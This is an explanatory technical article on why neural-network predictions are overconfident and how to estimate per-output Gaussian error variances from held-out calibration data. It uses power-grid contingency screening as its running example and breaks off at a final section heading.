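# Overconfident neural-network predictions and their calibration with per-output Gaussian error models

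## What does it mean for a predicted number to be overconfident?

Neural networks often predict quantities, such as the current on a power line, a patient's blood pressure or tomorrow's wind speed. They usually return one number per quantity, with no indication of how wrong it may be. Predictions are overconfident when their stated or implied errors are smaller than their actual errors, and a bare number, taken at face value, implies no error at all. A simple remedy is to measure the network's errors on cases not used in training and fit a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve) to the errors of each output. This distribution can then be used to calculate, for any predicted number, the probability that the true value lies above a given limit.

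Donnot, Guyon and colleagues (2018) applied this remedy to power grids in *Anticipating contingengies in power grids using fast neural net screening*. They wanted to find the equipment failures that would do the most harm when operators have time to examine only some of the possible failures properly.

### A slow simulator and a fast stand-in

Current heats the line that carries it, so every line has a thermal limit, a maximum flow above which the line might melt or break. When one line goes out of service, the power it carried moves to the others, and one of those may then exceed its limit. Unless operators act quickly, the overloaded line goes out of service too, and the outages can spread until they cause a blackout. Engineers call the sudden loss of one or more grid components a contingency. They write N-1 for the loss of one component, N-2 for two, and N-k for k.

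Operators have to anticipate such losses. *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/1485* (2017) defines the N-1 criterion as the rule that the components still in operation after a contingency can cope with the new situation without violating their limits. The regulation also requires each transmission operator to run a contingency analysis at least every 15 minutes.

To test a contingency, an operator deletes the line from a computer model of the grid and recalculates the flows everywhere else, a calculation called a power flow or load flow. On a grid of n lines, checking every single loss (N-1) takes n power flows, and checking every pair of losses (N-2) takes another n(n − 1)/2. According to Donnot and colleagues, one run of the French operator's simulator takes about 300 milliseconds. On a grid of 1,000 lines, running the cases one after another would take five minutes for the single losses and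 almost 42 hours for the 499,500 pairs. Donnot and colleagues describe operators who review the grid every five minutes.

More computing power helps, up to a point. The Midcontinent Independent System Operator in the United States works through more than 10,000 contingency cases every five minutes, according to *Enhancing Power Flow Estimation with Topology-Aware Gated Graph Neural Networks* (2025). But a full calculation for every credible contingency is still too slow to repeat after each action a controller might take, according to Manoharan (2026), in *Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift*. Renewable generation, electric transport and large data centres also add to the work by widening the range of conditions that operators must assess, according to Rahman, Qin and Kekatos (2026), in *AC Power Flow Contingency Analysis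 Using a Single Deep Neural Network*.

A neural network can therefore be useful as a surrogate, a fast approximate model that stands in for the slow, accurate simulator. In early experiments by Donnot and colleagues, a network predicted about 5,900 load flows a second, with the data already in memory. At that speed, all 500,500 single and double losses on the 1,000-line grid would take under a minute and a half. For each contingency, the network predicts the flow on every line, so it has one output per line, each with its own limit. A contingency counts as dangerous if the flow on at least one line still in service exceeds that line's limit.

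Since the network is only approximate, the operator uses it for screening. It scores every case, and the simulator then checks as many of the worst-looking ones as time allows. Manoharan describes the same process in current practice, with a simple linear formula in place of the network. Mistaking a harmless case for a dangerous one wastes one run of the simulator. Missing a dangerous case is much more serious, because the simulator may never check it. Its probability then stays in what Donnot and colleagues call the residual risk, the summed probability of the dangerous cases that nobody checked.

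### Terms and notation

The letter i numbers the outputs, one for each line of the grid.

| Symbol | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| yᵢ | true value | the value of output i that the slow simulator returns |
| ŷᵢ | point prediction | the surrogate's single number for output i, without any statement of its likely error |
| cᵢ | limit | the value that output i should not exceed |
| yᵢ − ŷᵢ | residual | the true value minus the predicted value, in one case |
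| σᵢ² | error variance | the mean of the squared residuals of output i; its square root σᵢ is the typical size of the error |

Here, "true" means the simulator's answer, which may differ from the current that would flow in the physical line.

Neural networks tend to predict a single number because of how people train them. Training usually minimises the squared error, and *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (Landsgesell, Knoll and Wenzel, 2026) notes that the ideal solution to that problem is the conditional mean, the average of the true values over all cases with the same inputs. Minimising the absolute error yields the median instead. Either way, the prediction leaves out the spread around that number, which can matter a great deal. In a toy example from the paper, the data fall into two separate clusters and the mean lies in the empty space between them, far from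 any of the data. Predicting only a single number is a design choice, since TabPFN and TabICL, two recent models for data in tables, output a whole distribution.

A predictive distribution assigns probabilities to the possible true values. The Gaussian, written N(μ, σ²), is the simplest common choice because it has only two parameters, a mean μ, which locates its peak, and a variance σ², which sets its width. About 68% of the probability lies within one σ of the mean and about 95% within two. The cumulative function Φ(z) is the probability that a Gaussian quantity with mean 0 and variance 1 is at most z, so Φ(0) = 0.5, Φ(1) ≈ 0.84 and Φ(2) ≈ 0.98. The Gaussian error model assumes that the residuals of output i follow N(0, σᵢ²), so the predictive distribution for a new case is N(ŷᵢ, σᵢ²), centred on the point prediction ŷᵢ.

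When a network predicts the output of a simulator that always returns the same answer for the same inputs, the probability attached to the prediction describes how often, over many cases, the network misses by a given amount. It does not describe chance in the grid. Landsgesell and colleagues distinguish the irreducible variability of a quantity from the uncertainty that comes from limited data, which more data can in principle reduce. If the network receives everything that the simulator does, its errors are reducible, because the conditional mean is then the simulator's answer and a perfect network would make no errors. Real networks do make errors, and the size of those errors has to be measured.

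The exceedance probability is the probability that the true value of an output lies above its limit, P(yᵢ > cᵢ). An operator needs this probability, but it is useful only if it is roughly right. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, separate two properties that a predictive distribution should have. Calibration is the statistical agreement between forecasts and outcomes, so checking it requires observed outcomes. If forecasts are calibrated, about one in ten of the events given a probability of 10% occurs. Sharpness is how concentrated the predictive distributions are, which depends only on the forecasts. Gneiting and colleagues recommend the sharpest forecasts that are still calibrated.

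A forecast can be calibrated without being useful. In simulations by Donnot and colleagues, 1.75% of single-line losses were unsafe. A forecaster who assigned a 1.75% probability to every single-line loss in that collection would be perfectly calibrated but no help in deciding which ones to check. Gneiting and colleagues make the same point with a forecaster who ignores the current weather and always issues the long-run distribution. This forecaster passes a standard calibration test, as a fully informed one does, but issues wider distributions.

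In *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty for (Re)calibration*, Wibbeke, Rohjans and colleagues (2026) complain that researchers use "calibration" both for a state, in which the uncertainty estimates are correct, and for the procedure meant to bring that state about. Donnot and colleagues mean the procedure when they "calibrate" σ on a calibration set, which consists of cases with known true values that were used neither to train the network nor to test the final method. The procedure does not guarantee the state. From here on, "calibrated" always describes the state.

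### Stated confidence and missing confidence

Most discussions of overconfident neural networks concern classifiers, which choose a category and assign a probability to that choice. Suppose a classifier assigns 99% to each of 1,000 answers. If it were calibrated, about 10 of them would be wrong. If 200 are wrong, it is right only 80% of the time, so it is overconfident. Anyone who has the correct answers can detect this by counting the errors.

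A regression network, which predicts quantities, can be overconfident in this way too if it outputs an uncertainty. Wibbeke and colleagues give the usual test, coverage, which is the share of true values that fall inside the predicted intervals. If a model's 95% intervals contain clearly fewer than 95% of the true values, the model is overconfident.

The network of Donnot and colleagues predicts a flow of, say, 95 with no estimate of uncertainty, so there is no stated confidence that counting its errors could show to be too high. The overconfidence enters when somebody compares the 95 with a limit of 100 and writes down "safe", as if the number were exact. Donnot and colleagues motivate their error model by remarking that neural networks tend to be "over confident", but the paper they cite for this, by Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, is about image classifiers that assigned high confidence to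 unrecognisable pictures. That is evidence about stated probabilities, and it does not carry over directly to a network that outputs none.

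## Why are neural networks overconfident, and are they still?

The way people train regression networks is reason enough to doubt a predicted flow of 95, even without evidence from classifiers. It also explains why the obvious ways of estimating a prediction's error tend to underestimate it.

### Squared-error training leaves out the spread

Suppose that the true value y varies among cases with the same inputs x, and that the network returns the number ŷ for all of them. The average squared error then splits into two parts:

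E[(y − ŷ)² | x] = Var(y | x) + (ŷ − E[y | x])²

The first part is the spread of the true values around their mean, and the second is the squared distance from that mean to the prediction. Only the second part depends on ŷ, so training can reduce the loss only by moving the prediction towards the conditional mean, as *Cross-Fitting for Neural Posterior Estimation* (Regier, 2026) also notes. The spread increases the loss but doesn't change which prediction is best. If two datasets have the same conditional means but different spreads, the ideal network makes the same predictions for both, so its predictions alone don't show how scattered the true values are.

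The same omission appears when squared-error training is derived from probabilities. Squared-error training is equivalent to assuming Gaussian errors with the same variance everywhere and choosing the predictions that make the training data most probable. Nix and Weigend (1994), in *Learning Local Error Bars for Nonlinear Regression*, point out that the terms for this constant variance traditionally drop out of the calculation. So ordinary training is consistent with a Gaussian error model but doesn't estimate the Gaussian's width.

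When a surrogate receives all of the simulator's inputs, the spread is zero and all of the error is in the second part, which the output also omits.

### Training residuals understate the errors on new data

Training provides one estimate of the network's error, the mean squared residual on the training data. This estimate is usually too small, because training adjusts the network to make those residuals small. For linear regression, the shortfall has an exact formula.

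We fit a linear model with p adjustable coefficients to n training cases by least squares. We assume that the model can represent the true means, and that each outcome is its true mean plus independent noise of variance σ², which is also the error variance a perfect model would have. In the fixed-design version, the new data are fresh outcomes at the same n inputs, so only the noise changes.

The noise in n outcomes can point in n independent directions, and p coefficients let the model follow it in p of them. On average, the fit absorbs a share p/n of the noise variance, and the training residuals contain only the rest:

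mean squared residual on the training data = σ²(1 − p/n)

A new outcome has its own noise, with variance σ². The prediction also still contains the old noise that the fit absorbed, which is now an error with variance σ²p/n. The two are independent, so their variances add:

mean squared residual on new outcomes = σ²(1 + p/n)

For n = 100, the formulas give the following values. The last column assumes that the noise is Gaussian and that all training cases influence the fit equally.

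| Coefficients p | Training data | New outcomes | New outcomes inside a "95%" interval based on training residuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9σ² | 1.1σ² | 92% |
| 50 | 0.5σ² | 1.5σ² | 74% |
| 90 | 0.1σ² | 1.9σ² | 35% |
| 100 | 0 | 2σ² | 0% |

With 50 coefficients, the errors on new outcomes have three times the variance of the training residuals, so an interval that should miss one outcome in 20 misses about one in four.

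*Revisiting Optimism and Model Complexity in the Wake of Overparameterized Machine Learning* (Patil, Du and Tibshirani, 2024) starts from Efron's optimism theorem, which holds for any fitting method. The theorem gives the gap between the two mean squared residuals as twice the average covariance between each training outcome and the model's prediction for it. This covariance measures how strongly an outcome pulls its own prediction towards itself. For least squares, the gap is 2σ²p/n, the difference between the two formulas above.

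Large neural networks can fit their training data exactly, which makes every training residual zero. An error model fitted to those residuals would be as overconfident as the prediction alone. A new outcome at a training input has its own noise, independent of the noise the network fitted. If both have variance σ², the mean squared residual for new outcomes is 2σ².

A network that fits its noisy training data exactly may still predict well at new inputs. For example, a curve could stay close to the true mean but bend sharply at each training point to pass through the noisy value. Almost everywhere else, its error variance would be close to the noise variance, σ². Patil and colleagues note that some exact fits approach this ideal as the training set grows. In their example, they fit linear models with up to 300 features to 100 cases, and the model that predicts best at new inputs has more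 than 100 features. *Asymptotic Optimism of Random-Design Linear and Kernel Regression Models* (Luo and Zhu, 2025) describes the gap between training and test error as largest when a model has just enough capacity to fit its training data exactly. The gap may shrink again as capacity increases further.

But for least squares, Rosset (2017) proves in *From Fixed-X to Random-X Regression* that predictions have higher bias and variance at newly drawn inputs than at the training inputs, so σ²(1 + p/n) underestimates the error there. An exact fit to the training data is therefore almost no guide to the size of the errors elsewhere.

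The formulas do not apply directly to a surrogate, because a simulator that always returns the same answer for a given input adds no noise. A surrogate that fits its training data exactly therefore makes errors only at new inputs. The gap between training error and error on new cases can still be large. Nix and Weigend trained a network to predict the intensity of a laser from 25 past values. Their training data came from 1,000 measurements, in which the only known noise was a small rounding error. After ordinary squared-error training, the mean squared error was 0.00125 of the signal's variance on the training data and 0.0156 on almost 24,000 further cases, about 12 times as much.

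### Networks that output their own variance

Nix and Weigend wanted the network itself to supply the missing spread, so they trained it with a Gaussian likelihood to output both a mean and a variance. Wong-Toi, Boyd and colleagues write in *Understanding Pathologies of Deep Heteroskedastic Regression* (2023) that, to their knowledge, Nix and Weigend were the first to do this. "Heteroskedastic" means that the variance can differ from one input to another.

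Call the stated variance v. Nobody has true values of v to train on, so the network has to learn it indirectly, from how probable the stated distributions make the training data. For one case with residual r = y − ŷ, training minimises the following loss, apart from a constant:

½ [ln v + r²/v]

The second term becomes large when the network predicts a small variance but makes a large error. The first term penalizes predicting a large variance everywhere. The derivative with respect to v is (v − r²)/(2v²), which is zero at v = r². If the network must predict the same v for many similar cases, the best value is their mean squared residual. This estimate is sensible as long as the training residuals resemble the residuals on new data.

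If the network is flexible enough to match the predicted variance v to the squared residual r² of each training case, the Gaussian loss per case becomes ln|r| + ½. This is 0.5 for a residual of 1, about −1.8 for a residual of 0.1 and about −4.1 for a residual of 0.01. Each tenfold reduction in the residual lowers the loss by another 2.3, without limit. With squared error, going from 0.1 to 0.01 would lower the loss by less than 0.01, so there is little incentive to fit the last bit of noise.

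If the residual reaches zero, the term r²/v vanishes, leaving only ln v, which keeps falling as v shrinks. *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression* (Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues, 2026) adds that the collapse accelerates, because the slope of the loss is then 1/(2v), which gets steeper as v shrinks. According to Wong-Toi and colleagues, a single perfectly fitted case is enough to make the loss unstable. Even a heavily smoothed prediction can pass through a data point by chance. The damage appears on new data, where an error of 1 with a predicted σ of 0.01 amounts to 100 predicted standard deviations.

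Nix and Weigend warned that training the variance on the same data as the mean could make the network seriously underestimate the variance. They therefore split their data in half, trained the mean on one half, and then trained the variance on the squared errors in the other. In a final phase, they split the data again, trained both outputs together on one half, and stopped when the loss on the other half reached its minimum.

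On artificial data with Gaussian noise and 1,000 training cases, the predicted standard deviations were almost perfectly calibrated. On new cases, 94.6% of the errors were smaller than two predicted standard deviations, compared with 95.4% for an exact Gaussian. On the laser data, the share was 94.9% in training but only 88.0% on new cases.

Wong-Toi and colleagues mapped the failure in more recent networks by training many of them, each with three hidden layers of 128 units, on simulated curves, four small public datasets and a climate dataset. They varied the strength of two penalties, one on the complexity of the predicted mean and one on the complexity of the predicted variance. When the mean penalty was weak, the mean fitted the training data almost exactly and the stated standard deviations were almost zero. When the mean penalty was strong and the variance penalty was weak, the mean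 became flat and the model fitted every residual as noise. Both outputs worked well on new data only in a region between these extremes, and some of its boundaries were sharp. They also proved that an idealised mathematical version of the problem has no solution without penalties.

They recommend tuning the penalties, and offer a way to search along one line of settings instead of a whole grid. Jordahn and colleagues object that such tuning is often not feasible for very large networks. They also question whether restraining the mean is the right approach, since large networks can predict better after fitting their training data exactly. In their experiments, many existing methods performed strongly once the predicted variances were rescaled on held-out data, but without held-out data the variances shrank to nearly zero.

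Regier's experiments show that a milder form of overconfidence persists after careful training. The networks inferred unknown quantities from simulated data in three artificial problems, each with 10,000 training examples. Regier tuned every network over 100 trials and used early stopping, which ends training when performance on separate validation data stops improving. When a network learned the mean and the spread from the same examples, its squared errors on new data were up to 1.51 times the predicted variance, so its typical error was up to about 23% larger than predicted.

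Early stopping was not enough. In one training run, the predicted means improved for 337 passes through the data while the match between predicted and actual errors steadily worsened, so no stopping point was best for both. Regier instead trained ten networks to predict the mean, each without a different tenth of the data, and fitted the spread to the errors on the omitted tenths. The ratio of squared error to predicted variance was then within a few percent of 1 in every case except one, where it was 1.15.

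The grid network of Donnot and colleagues has no variance output, so this collapse cannot happen to it. An error model fitted to its training residuals would still be too narrow for the same underlying reason. They avoid that by measuring the errors on a separate calibration set.

### Classifiers then and now

The grid papers don't give any of these mechanisms as a reason for expecting overconfidence. *Optimization of computational budget for power system risk assessment* (Donnot, Guyon and colleagues, 2018) estimates the total risk of a grid state using nearly the same error model as their ranking paper. Both papers cite only *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) to support the premise that neural networks are overconfident.

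Nguyen and colleagues evolved images by random mutation, keeping the changes that raised a classifier's confidence. After 200 generations, a network trained on handwritten digits assigned a median confidence of 99.99% to images that look nothing like digits. They had less success with a network trained on ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories. Its median confidence was 88% for images with regular patterns and 22% for images that resembled static.

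The search selected images for high confidence, so these figures do not measure how often a classifier is overconfident on ordinary images, or how large a regression network's errors are.

In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), Guo, Pleiss and colleagues tested classifiers on ordinary data. They grouped the predictions by confidence, took the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaged these differences. The result, called the expected calibration error, was typically between 4% and 10%. On CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 categories, it was 16.53% for a network with 110 layers and 4.85% for an older design with five. These errors surprised Guo and colleagues because earlier research had found neural networks well calibrated on tasks with two categories.

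"On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks" found that calibration got worse in deeper or wider networks and with weaker weight decay, a penalty on large weights. The paper does not claim to have shown causes, but its explanation resembles the collapse of a stated variance. Once a classifier gets almost all of its training cases right, it can still lower its loss by becoming more confident. In one training run, the test error fell from 29% to 27% while the predicted probabilities got worse.

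Some more recent image classifiers are underconfident, meaning that they are right more often than their stated confidence implies. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) compared three older models with three that they call current-generation, and found that the current models were underconfident on familiar ImageNet pictures. ConvNeXt, a current model, classified 86.2% of the pictures correctly and had a calibration error of 0.094. The older Vision Transformer classified 81.8% correctly and had a calibration error of 0.038. As in 2017, the more accurate network had the worse calibration.

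Under the distribution shift of ImageNet-V2, a later set of 10,000 pictures gathered by the original procedure, the calibration error of the older models rose by 0.016 to 0.051, while that of the current models fell by 0.022 to 0.037. The current models improved partly by accident, because shift generally raises confidence relative to accuracy, which offset some of their initial underconfidence. Correcting the probabilities beforehand on familiar pictures could even make calibration worse under severe shift.

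The underconfidence may also depend on having a lot of similar training data. Hekler and colleagues retrained four of the designs on medical images, then corrupted the skin images among them in various ways. Calibration error again rose with classification error, even for the current designs. They suspect the earlier robustness came from pretraining on huge collections of similar images, but they did not run experiments to separate the possible causes.

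### What remains to be measured

There is less evidence on regression networks. In *A Large-Scale Study of Probabilistic Calibration in Neural Network Regression*, Dheur and Ben Taieb (2023) trained networks that output whole distributions on 57 datasets of up to 50,000 cases each. They checked whether the true values in held-out data fell below each predicted quantile as often as they should.

After correcting for the number of tests, they rejected the hypothesis of perfect calibration for 11 of the 57 datasets. But they also remark that most datasets had a p-value of zero, which would survive the correction, so 11 may be too low. Miscalibration varied considerably between datasets. Their summary measure does not distinguish distributions that are too narrow from ones that are too wide, so the count may include underconfident networks as well as overconfident ones.

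Any neural network that makes errors, however new or accurate it is, is overconfident if its point predictions are taken as exact. If a prediction comes with a stated σ, that σ may still be too small. A σ taken from training residuals probably is, but the linear formula does not give the size of the shortfall for a neural network. A σ from any other source could be too small or too large. Checking σ for a particular network, output and set of operating conditions requires true values that played no part in training.

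## How is an error variance estimated for each output from held-out data?

The estimator itself is short. For a network that has finished training, it has five steps:

1. Freeze the network, so that its weights no longer change.
2. Collect m calibration cases that resemble the cases the network will meet in use and that played no part in training it.
3. Run both the network and the simulator on every case, and express both results in the same physical units, such as amperes.
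4. For each output i and each case j, subtract the prediction from the simulator's value to get the residual rᵢⱼ.
5. For each output, average the squared residuals:

σ̂ᵢ² = (r²ᵢ₁ + r²ᵢ₂ + … + r²ᵢₘ) / m

The hat marks an estimate of the true error variance σᵢ², which we could know exactly only with an unlimited supply of calibration cases. The units in step 3 need attention because many networks work with rescaled quantities. Donnot, Guyon and colleagues (2018) introduced the grid network in *Fast Power system security analysis with Guided Dropout* and standardised all inputs and outputs before training. A σ measured on that scale cannot be compared directly with a limit in amperes.

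For the ranking work, Donnot and colleagues used a test grid with 118 nodes and 186 lines, so they needed 186 error variances. Their calibration set had 75 grid states, each with a different pattern of production and consumption. For every state they simulated all 186 single-line losses and all 17,205 double losses, for a total of 1,304,325 simulator runs.

*Two-Phase Rapid Simulation-Based Inference with Differentiable Simulators* (2026) uses the same error model. It treats the residuals of each simulator output as Gaussian with mean zero, gives each output its own variance, and assumes no correlation between outputs. In one version, the user supplies the variances as constants.

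### The Gaussian assumption leads to the mean squared residual

Suppose that the m residuals of one output are independent draws from N(0, v), where v is the unknown variance. The logarithm of their joint probability density is

−(m/2) ln(2πv) − (r₁² + … + rₘ²)/(2v)

The maximum-likelihood estimate is the v that makes this as large as possible. The derivative with respect to v is

−m/(2v) + (r₁² + … + rₘ²)/(2v²)

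The derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to v is positive for small v, negative for large v, and zero only where v equals the mean squared residual. The negative log-likelihood is the Gaussian loss that Nix and Weigend minimised, but the residuals are now fixed, so fitting v can't shrink them towards zero and make the variance collapse.

Errors on neighbouring lines are probably correlated, but even if the model allowed for correlations between outputs, the maximum-likelihood variance of each output would still be its mean squared residual. Correlations matter only when someone combines several outputs into one probability.

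The mean squared residual estimates the typical squared error whatever distribution the errors follow. The Gaussian assumption matters when σ is used to calculate probabilities. In their risk-assessment paper, Donnot and colleagues call the Gaussian model "really simplistic" but sufficient for their needs.

Both 2018 grid papers use σᵢ for the mean squared residual, without a square root, and call it the variance of the Gaussian. Their formulas are consistent, but many software functions take the standard deviation, so a reader who passes them the published σᵢ gets a distribution of the wrong width. Whether it is too wide or too narrow depends on the units. A variance of 100 A² corresponds to a standard deviation of 10 A, so using 100 A makes the distribution ten times too wide. In kiloamperes, the same variance is 0.0001 kA² and the standard deviation is 0.01 kA, so using 0.0001 kA makes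 the distribution a hundred times too narrow.

### A constant bias ends up in the variance

Here are five invented residuals, in amperes, for each of two lines.

| | Line A | Line B |
|---|---|---|
| Residuals | −4, 1, 3, −2, 2 | 5, 3, 6, 4, 2 |
| Squared residuals | 16, 1, 9, 4, 4 | 25, 9, 36, 16, 4 |
| Mean residual | 0 | 4 |
| Mean squared residual, σ̂² | 6.8 | 18 |
| σ̂ | 2.6 | 4.2 |

Line B has the larger σ̂, but its residuals are less scattered than those of line A. The network predicts too low on line B every time, by 4 A on average. The mean squared residual includes this bias because it always splits into two parts:

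mean squared residual = (mean residual)² + variance of the residuals around their mean

For line B, 18 = 16 + 2. Almost all of the "variance" is a constant error.

One could subtract the mean residual first, which means adding 4 A to every prediction for line B and using a variance of 2. (Dividing by m − 1 instead of m, the usual correction after estimating a mean from the same data, gives 2.5.) If the network predicts 95 A, the zero-mean model gives N(95, 18), with a 95% interval from 86.7 to 103.3 A, while the shifted model gives N(99, 2), with a 95% interval from 96.2 to 101.8 A.

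When the network predicts too low, the zero-mean model underestimates the risk of exceeding a nearby limit and overestimates the risk of exceeding a distant one. It puts 12% of its probability above 100 A, while the shifted model puts 24% there. Above 105 A, the zero-mean model puts 0.9% and the shifted model about 0.001%.

A small bias has little effect on the estimate. If the mean residual is a fifth of the residuals' standard deviation, it raises σ̂² by 4% and σ̂ by 2%. A large bias is worth subtracting if it is stable, but this assumes that the network's average error will be the same on future data. The zero-mean model only assumes that errors will stay about the same size. The mean residual is easy to report alongside σ̂ and shows whether the bias is large enough to matter.

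In the risk-assessment paper, Donnot and colleagues correct a bias in the danger scores, not in the predicted flow on each line. They give each contingency a score between 0 and 1 and compare it over the calibration set with the true outcome, which is 1 for dangerous and 0 for harmless. They then subtract the average difference from every score and replace negative results with zero. Because this correction is a single number for the whole grid, it can't correct the predicted flow on a line where the network always underestimates it. They also call the corrected score unbiased, although replacing negative values with zero raises the average again.

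### Calibration cases should be new to the network and absent from the test

Training residuals usually understate σ. Validation residuals tend to understate it too, but by less, because choosing the best of many networks by validation error tends to favor one whose validation errors happened to be small.

*Good Practice Guide for quantifying uncertainties for machine learning models* (Harris, Bench and colleagues, 2026) requires a calibration set separate from the training and validation sets. The guide concerns medical measurements from optical pulse sensors. One method it describes sorts predictions into groups by the variance the network predicts, then replaces the predicted variance in each group with the group's mean squared residual. If all predictions are in one group, this method is the same as the per-output estimator.

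A separate test set is also needed to check σ̂. A natural check is the ratio Regier used, the mean squared error divided by the stated variance, which should be close to 1. On the data used to estimate σ̂², this ratio is exactly 1 by construction, even if the network predicts poorly on other data. The check can therefore detect a wrong σ̂ only on data that were not used to estimate it.

The data should also be split by whole grid states. Two contingencies in the same state share their production and consumption, so testing on one partly repeats calibrating on the other. In the risk-assessment paper, Donnot and colleagues used 100 grid states for calibration and 100 others for testing, and they had used none of the 200 for training or validation.

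### A million rows can contain 75 independent pieces of evidence

An estimate from a finite calibration set will miss the true σ² by some amount. For residuals with mean zero, the size of that sampling error depends on their kurtosis, κ = E[r⁴]/σ⁴, which measures how much the occasional very large error contributes. The variance of a single squared residual is E[r⁴] − σ⁴, or (κ − 1)σ⁴. Averaging m independent ones divides it by m, so

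relative standard error of σ̂² = √((κ − 1)/m)

Gaussian residuals have κ = 3, so the relative standard error of σ̂² is √(2/m). The relative error of σ̂ is about half as large, because a small percentage change in a number changes its square by about twice that percentage. Heavier tails make the estimate less precise. With m = 75, the relative standard error of σ̂² is 26% when κ = 6, compared with 16% for Gaussian residuals.

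The uncertainty in σ̂ also widens the distribution of the next error. If the residuals are independent and Gaussian with mean zero, the next residual divided by σ̂ follows Student's t-distribution with m degrees of freedom, which has heavier tails than the Gaussian, so a 95% interval needs a multiplier above 1.96. If an estimated mean is subtracted first, there are m − 1 degrees of freedom and the width grows by a further factor of √(1 + 1/m).

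| Independent residuals m | Standard error of σ̂² | Correct multiplier for a 95% interval | Actual coverage of ±1.96σ̂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 63% | 2.57 | 89% |
| 10 | 45% | 2.23 | 92% |
| 30 | 26% | 2.04 | 94% |
| 75 | 16% | 1.99 | 95% |

For line A in the example, the correction widens the interval from ±5.1 A to ±6.7 A. With 75 residuals, it barely changes a 95% interval but has a larger effect on tail probabilities. The probability of an error above 3σ̂ is 0.13% under the Gaussian and 0.18% under the t-distribution with 75 degrees of freedom.

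For the power grid, m is probably smaller than the 1.3 million residuals available for each line, because 17,391 of them come from each grid state. If the network misjudges a line's flow because of an unusual pattern of wind production, it will probably misjudge it in a similar way after thousands of different line losses. The standard error of σ̂² is therefore probably larger than the 0.1% or so it would be if the residuals were independent.

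The effective number of independent residuals is the row count divided by 1 + (k − 1)ρ, where k is the number of contingencies per grid state and ρ is the correlation between the squared residuals of two contingencies in the same state.

| Correlation ρ | Effective number of residuals | Standard error of σ̂² |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,304,325 | 0.1% |
| 0.01 | about 7,500 | 1.6% |
| 0.1 | about 750 | 5% |
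| 1 | 75 | 16% |

Even a correlation of 0.01 removes more than 99% of the apparent evidence. In the last row, all contingencies in a state repeat the same information, and the uncertainty is about 16% for σ̂² and 8% for σ̂. With the 100 states of the risk-assessment paper, these would fall to 14% and 7%. Counting grid states is safer unless someone has measured ρ, but it does not give a strict upper limit on the uncertainty, because heavy tails or similarity between grid states close together in time would increase it.

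Measuring the sampling error does not require knowing ρ or κ. Each line has a mean squared residual in each of the 75 states. The standard deviation of those 75 numbers, divided by √75, is the standard error of σ̂² as long as the states are independent.

A check on new data also has sampling error. The ranking paper's test set has 25 grid states. If each state again counts as one Gaussian residual, the ratio of test error to calibrated variance for a single line has a standard error of about √(2/75 + 2/25), or 33%, so a line whose σ² was 30% too small could easily pass the check.

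By the same arithmetic, simulator time would be better used on more grid states, with fewer contingencies in each. With ρ = 0.1, spreading 1.3 million runs over 7,500 grid states, with 174 randomly chosen contingencies in each, would give an effective sample of about 71,000 instead of 750. On a large grid, there is little alternative to sampling contingencies. The French extra-high-voltage grid has 2,735 lines, according to Donnot and colleagues. At 300 milliseconds a run, simulating every double loss for a single grid state, one after another, would take 13 days.

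### Double losses dominate the average

More data can't correct an average over the wrong mixture of cases. Of the 17,391 contingencies in each grid state, 17,205 are double losses, or 98.9%. With equal weight for every simulation, the variance of a line is

σ² = 0.011 × σ²(single losses) + 0.989 × σ²(double losses)

If the typical error on some line were 2 A after single losses and 4 A after double losses, the pooled σ would be 3.98 A. This would be about right for double losses but almost twice the typical error for single losses. The 2018 papers do not report separate variances for the two groups, so the possibility that single losses receive the wrong σ is inferred from the published design.

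The held-out data also mix single and double losses in different proportions from those that occur in practice. Donnot and colleagues assume a probability of 0.0054 for each single loss and 0.000029 for each double loss. When these are multiplied by the number of cases of each kind, single losses account for about two thirds of the total probability. Weighting the residuals by these probabilities would give a pooled σ of 2.8 A in the example, which describes the average event better but fits neither group.

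*PFΔ* (2025), a benchmark for surrogates of power-flow simulators, reports errors after single and double losses on a 118-node grid. It measures error as the power imbalance that the predictions imply at each node, which is only a rough guide to errors in line currents. The most accurate network, trained on the intact grid and single losses, had a mean imbalance of 0.059 after single losses and 0.077 after double losses, which is 31% higher. If errors in line currents differed by the same percentage, pooling the two groups would make σ about 30% too large for single losses. Training on double losses as well narrowed the gap in imbalance to about 13%.

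But the order reversed when the same network had trained only on the intact grid, with an imbalance of 0.70 after single losses and 0.56 after double losses. The order is also uncertain for the grid network of Donnot and colleagues. They trained one version only on single losses, so double losses should be harder for it. For the other version, about 96% of the contingencies simulated for training and validation were double losses, so single losses could be the less familiar group.

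Other recent results are mostly consistent with double losses being harder. In *PowerModelsGAT-AI* (2026), the mean absolute voltage error on a 14-node grid was 0.00033 of the nominal voltage when the grid was intact and 0.00072 after double losses, though the paper describes errors of this size as small. *Gradient-Free Topology Adaptation for Power Flow Surrogates via In-Context Whitening* (2026) tests a correction for surrogates that are not retrained after an outage. After double losses, the correction cut the mean absolute error by factors of 28, 18 and 8 on grids of 30, 118 and 300 nodes. These reductions were larger than those after single losses, which the paper links to the more severe change in the grid.

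Estimating two variances per line, one for single losses and one for double losses, would remove this problem without any extra simulator runs. Each estimate would still use all 75 grid states. The distinction matters more if operators recalibrate during operation using the single-loss simulations they already run, as Donnot and colleagues suggest. The variances would then come entirely from single losses, and the resulting σ may be too small for double losses.

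Prediction error also varies among single-line outages. *Meta-model Neural Process for Probabilistic Power Flow under Varying N-1 System Topologies* (2025) compared voltage predictions after the loss of different lines on a small grid. The neural network was least accurate for the most severe outage, which pushed voltages below their permitted range. The paper recommends grouping severe outages separately from milder ones.

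The finest such grouping would give each monitored line a separate variance for every other line that might fail. On the 186-line grid, that makes 34,410 variances for single-line failures alone, each estimated from 75 residuals and uncertain by about 16% if those residuals are Gaussian. How much precision is lost by not pooling depends on ρ, the correlation between errors within a grid state. If it is strong, separate variances lose little precision, because pooling thousands of contingencies would add little. If it is weak, pooling makes σ̂ much more precise, but σ̂ then describes a mixture of cases that may not include the one an operator is worried about.

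## When is one fixed variance per output not enough?

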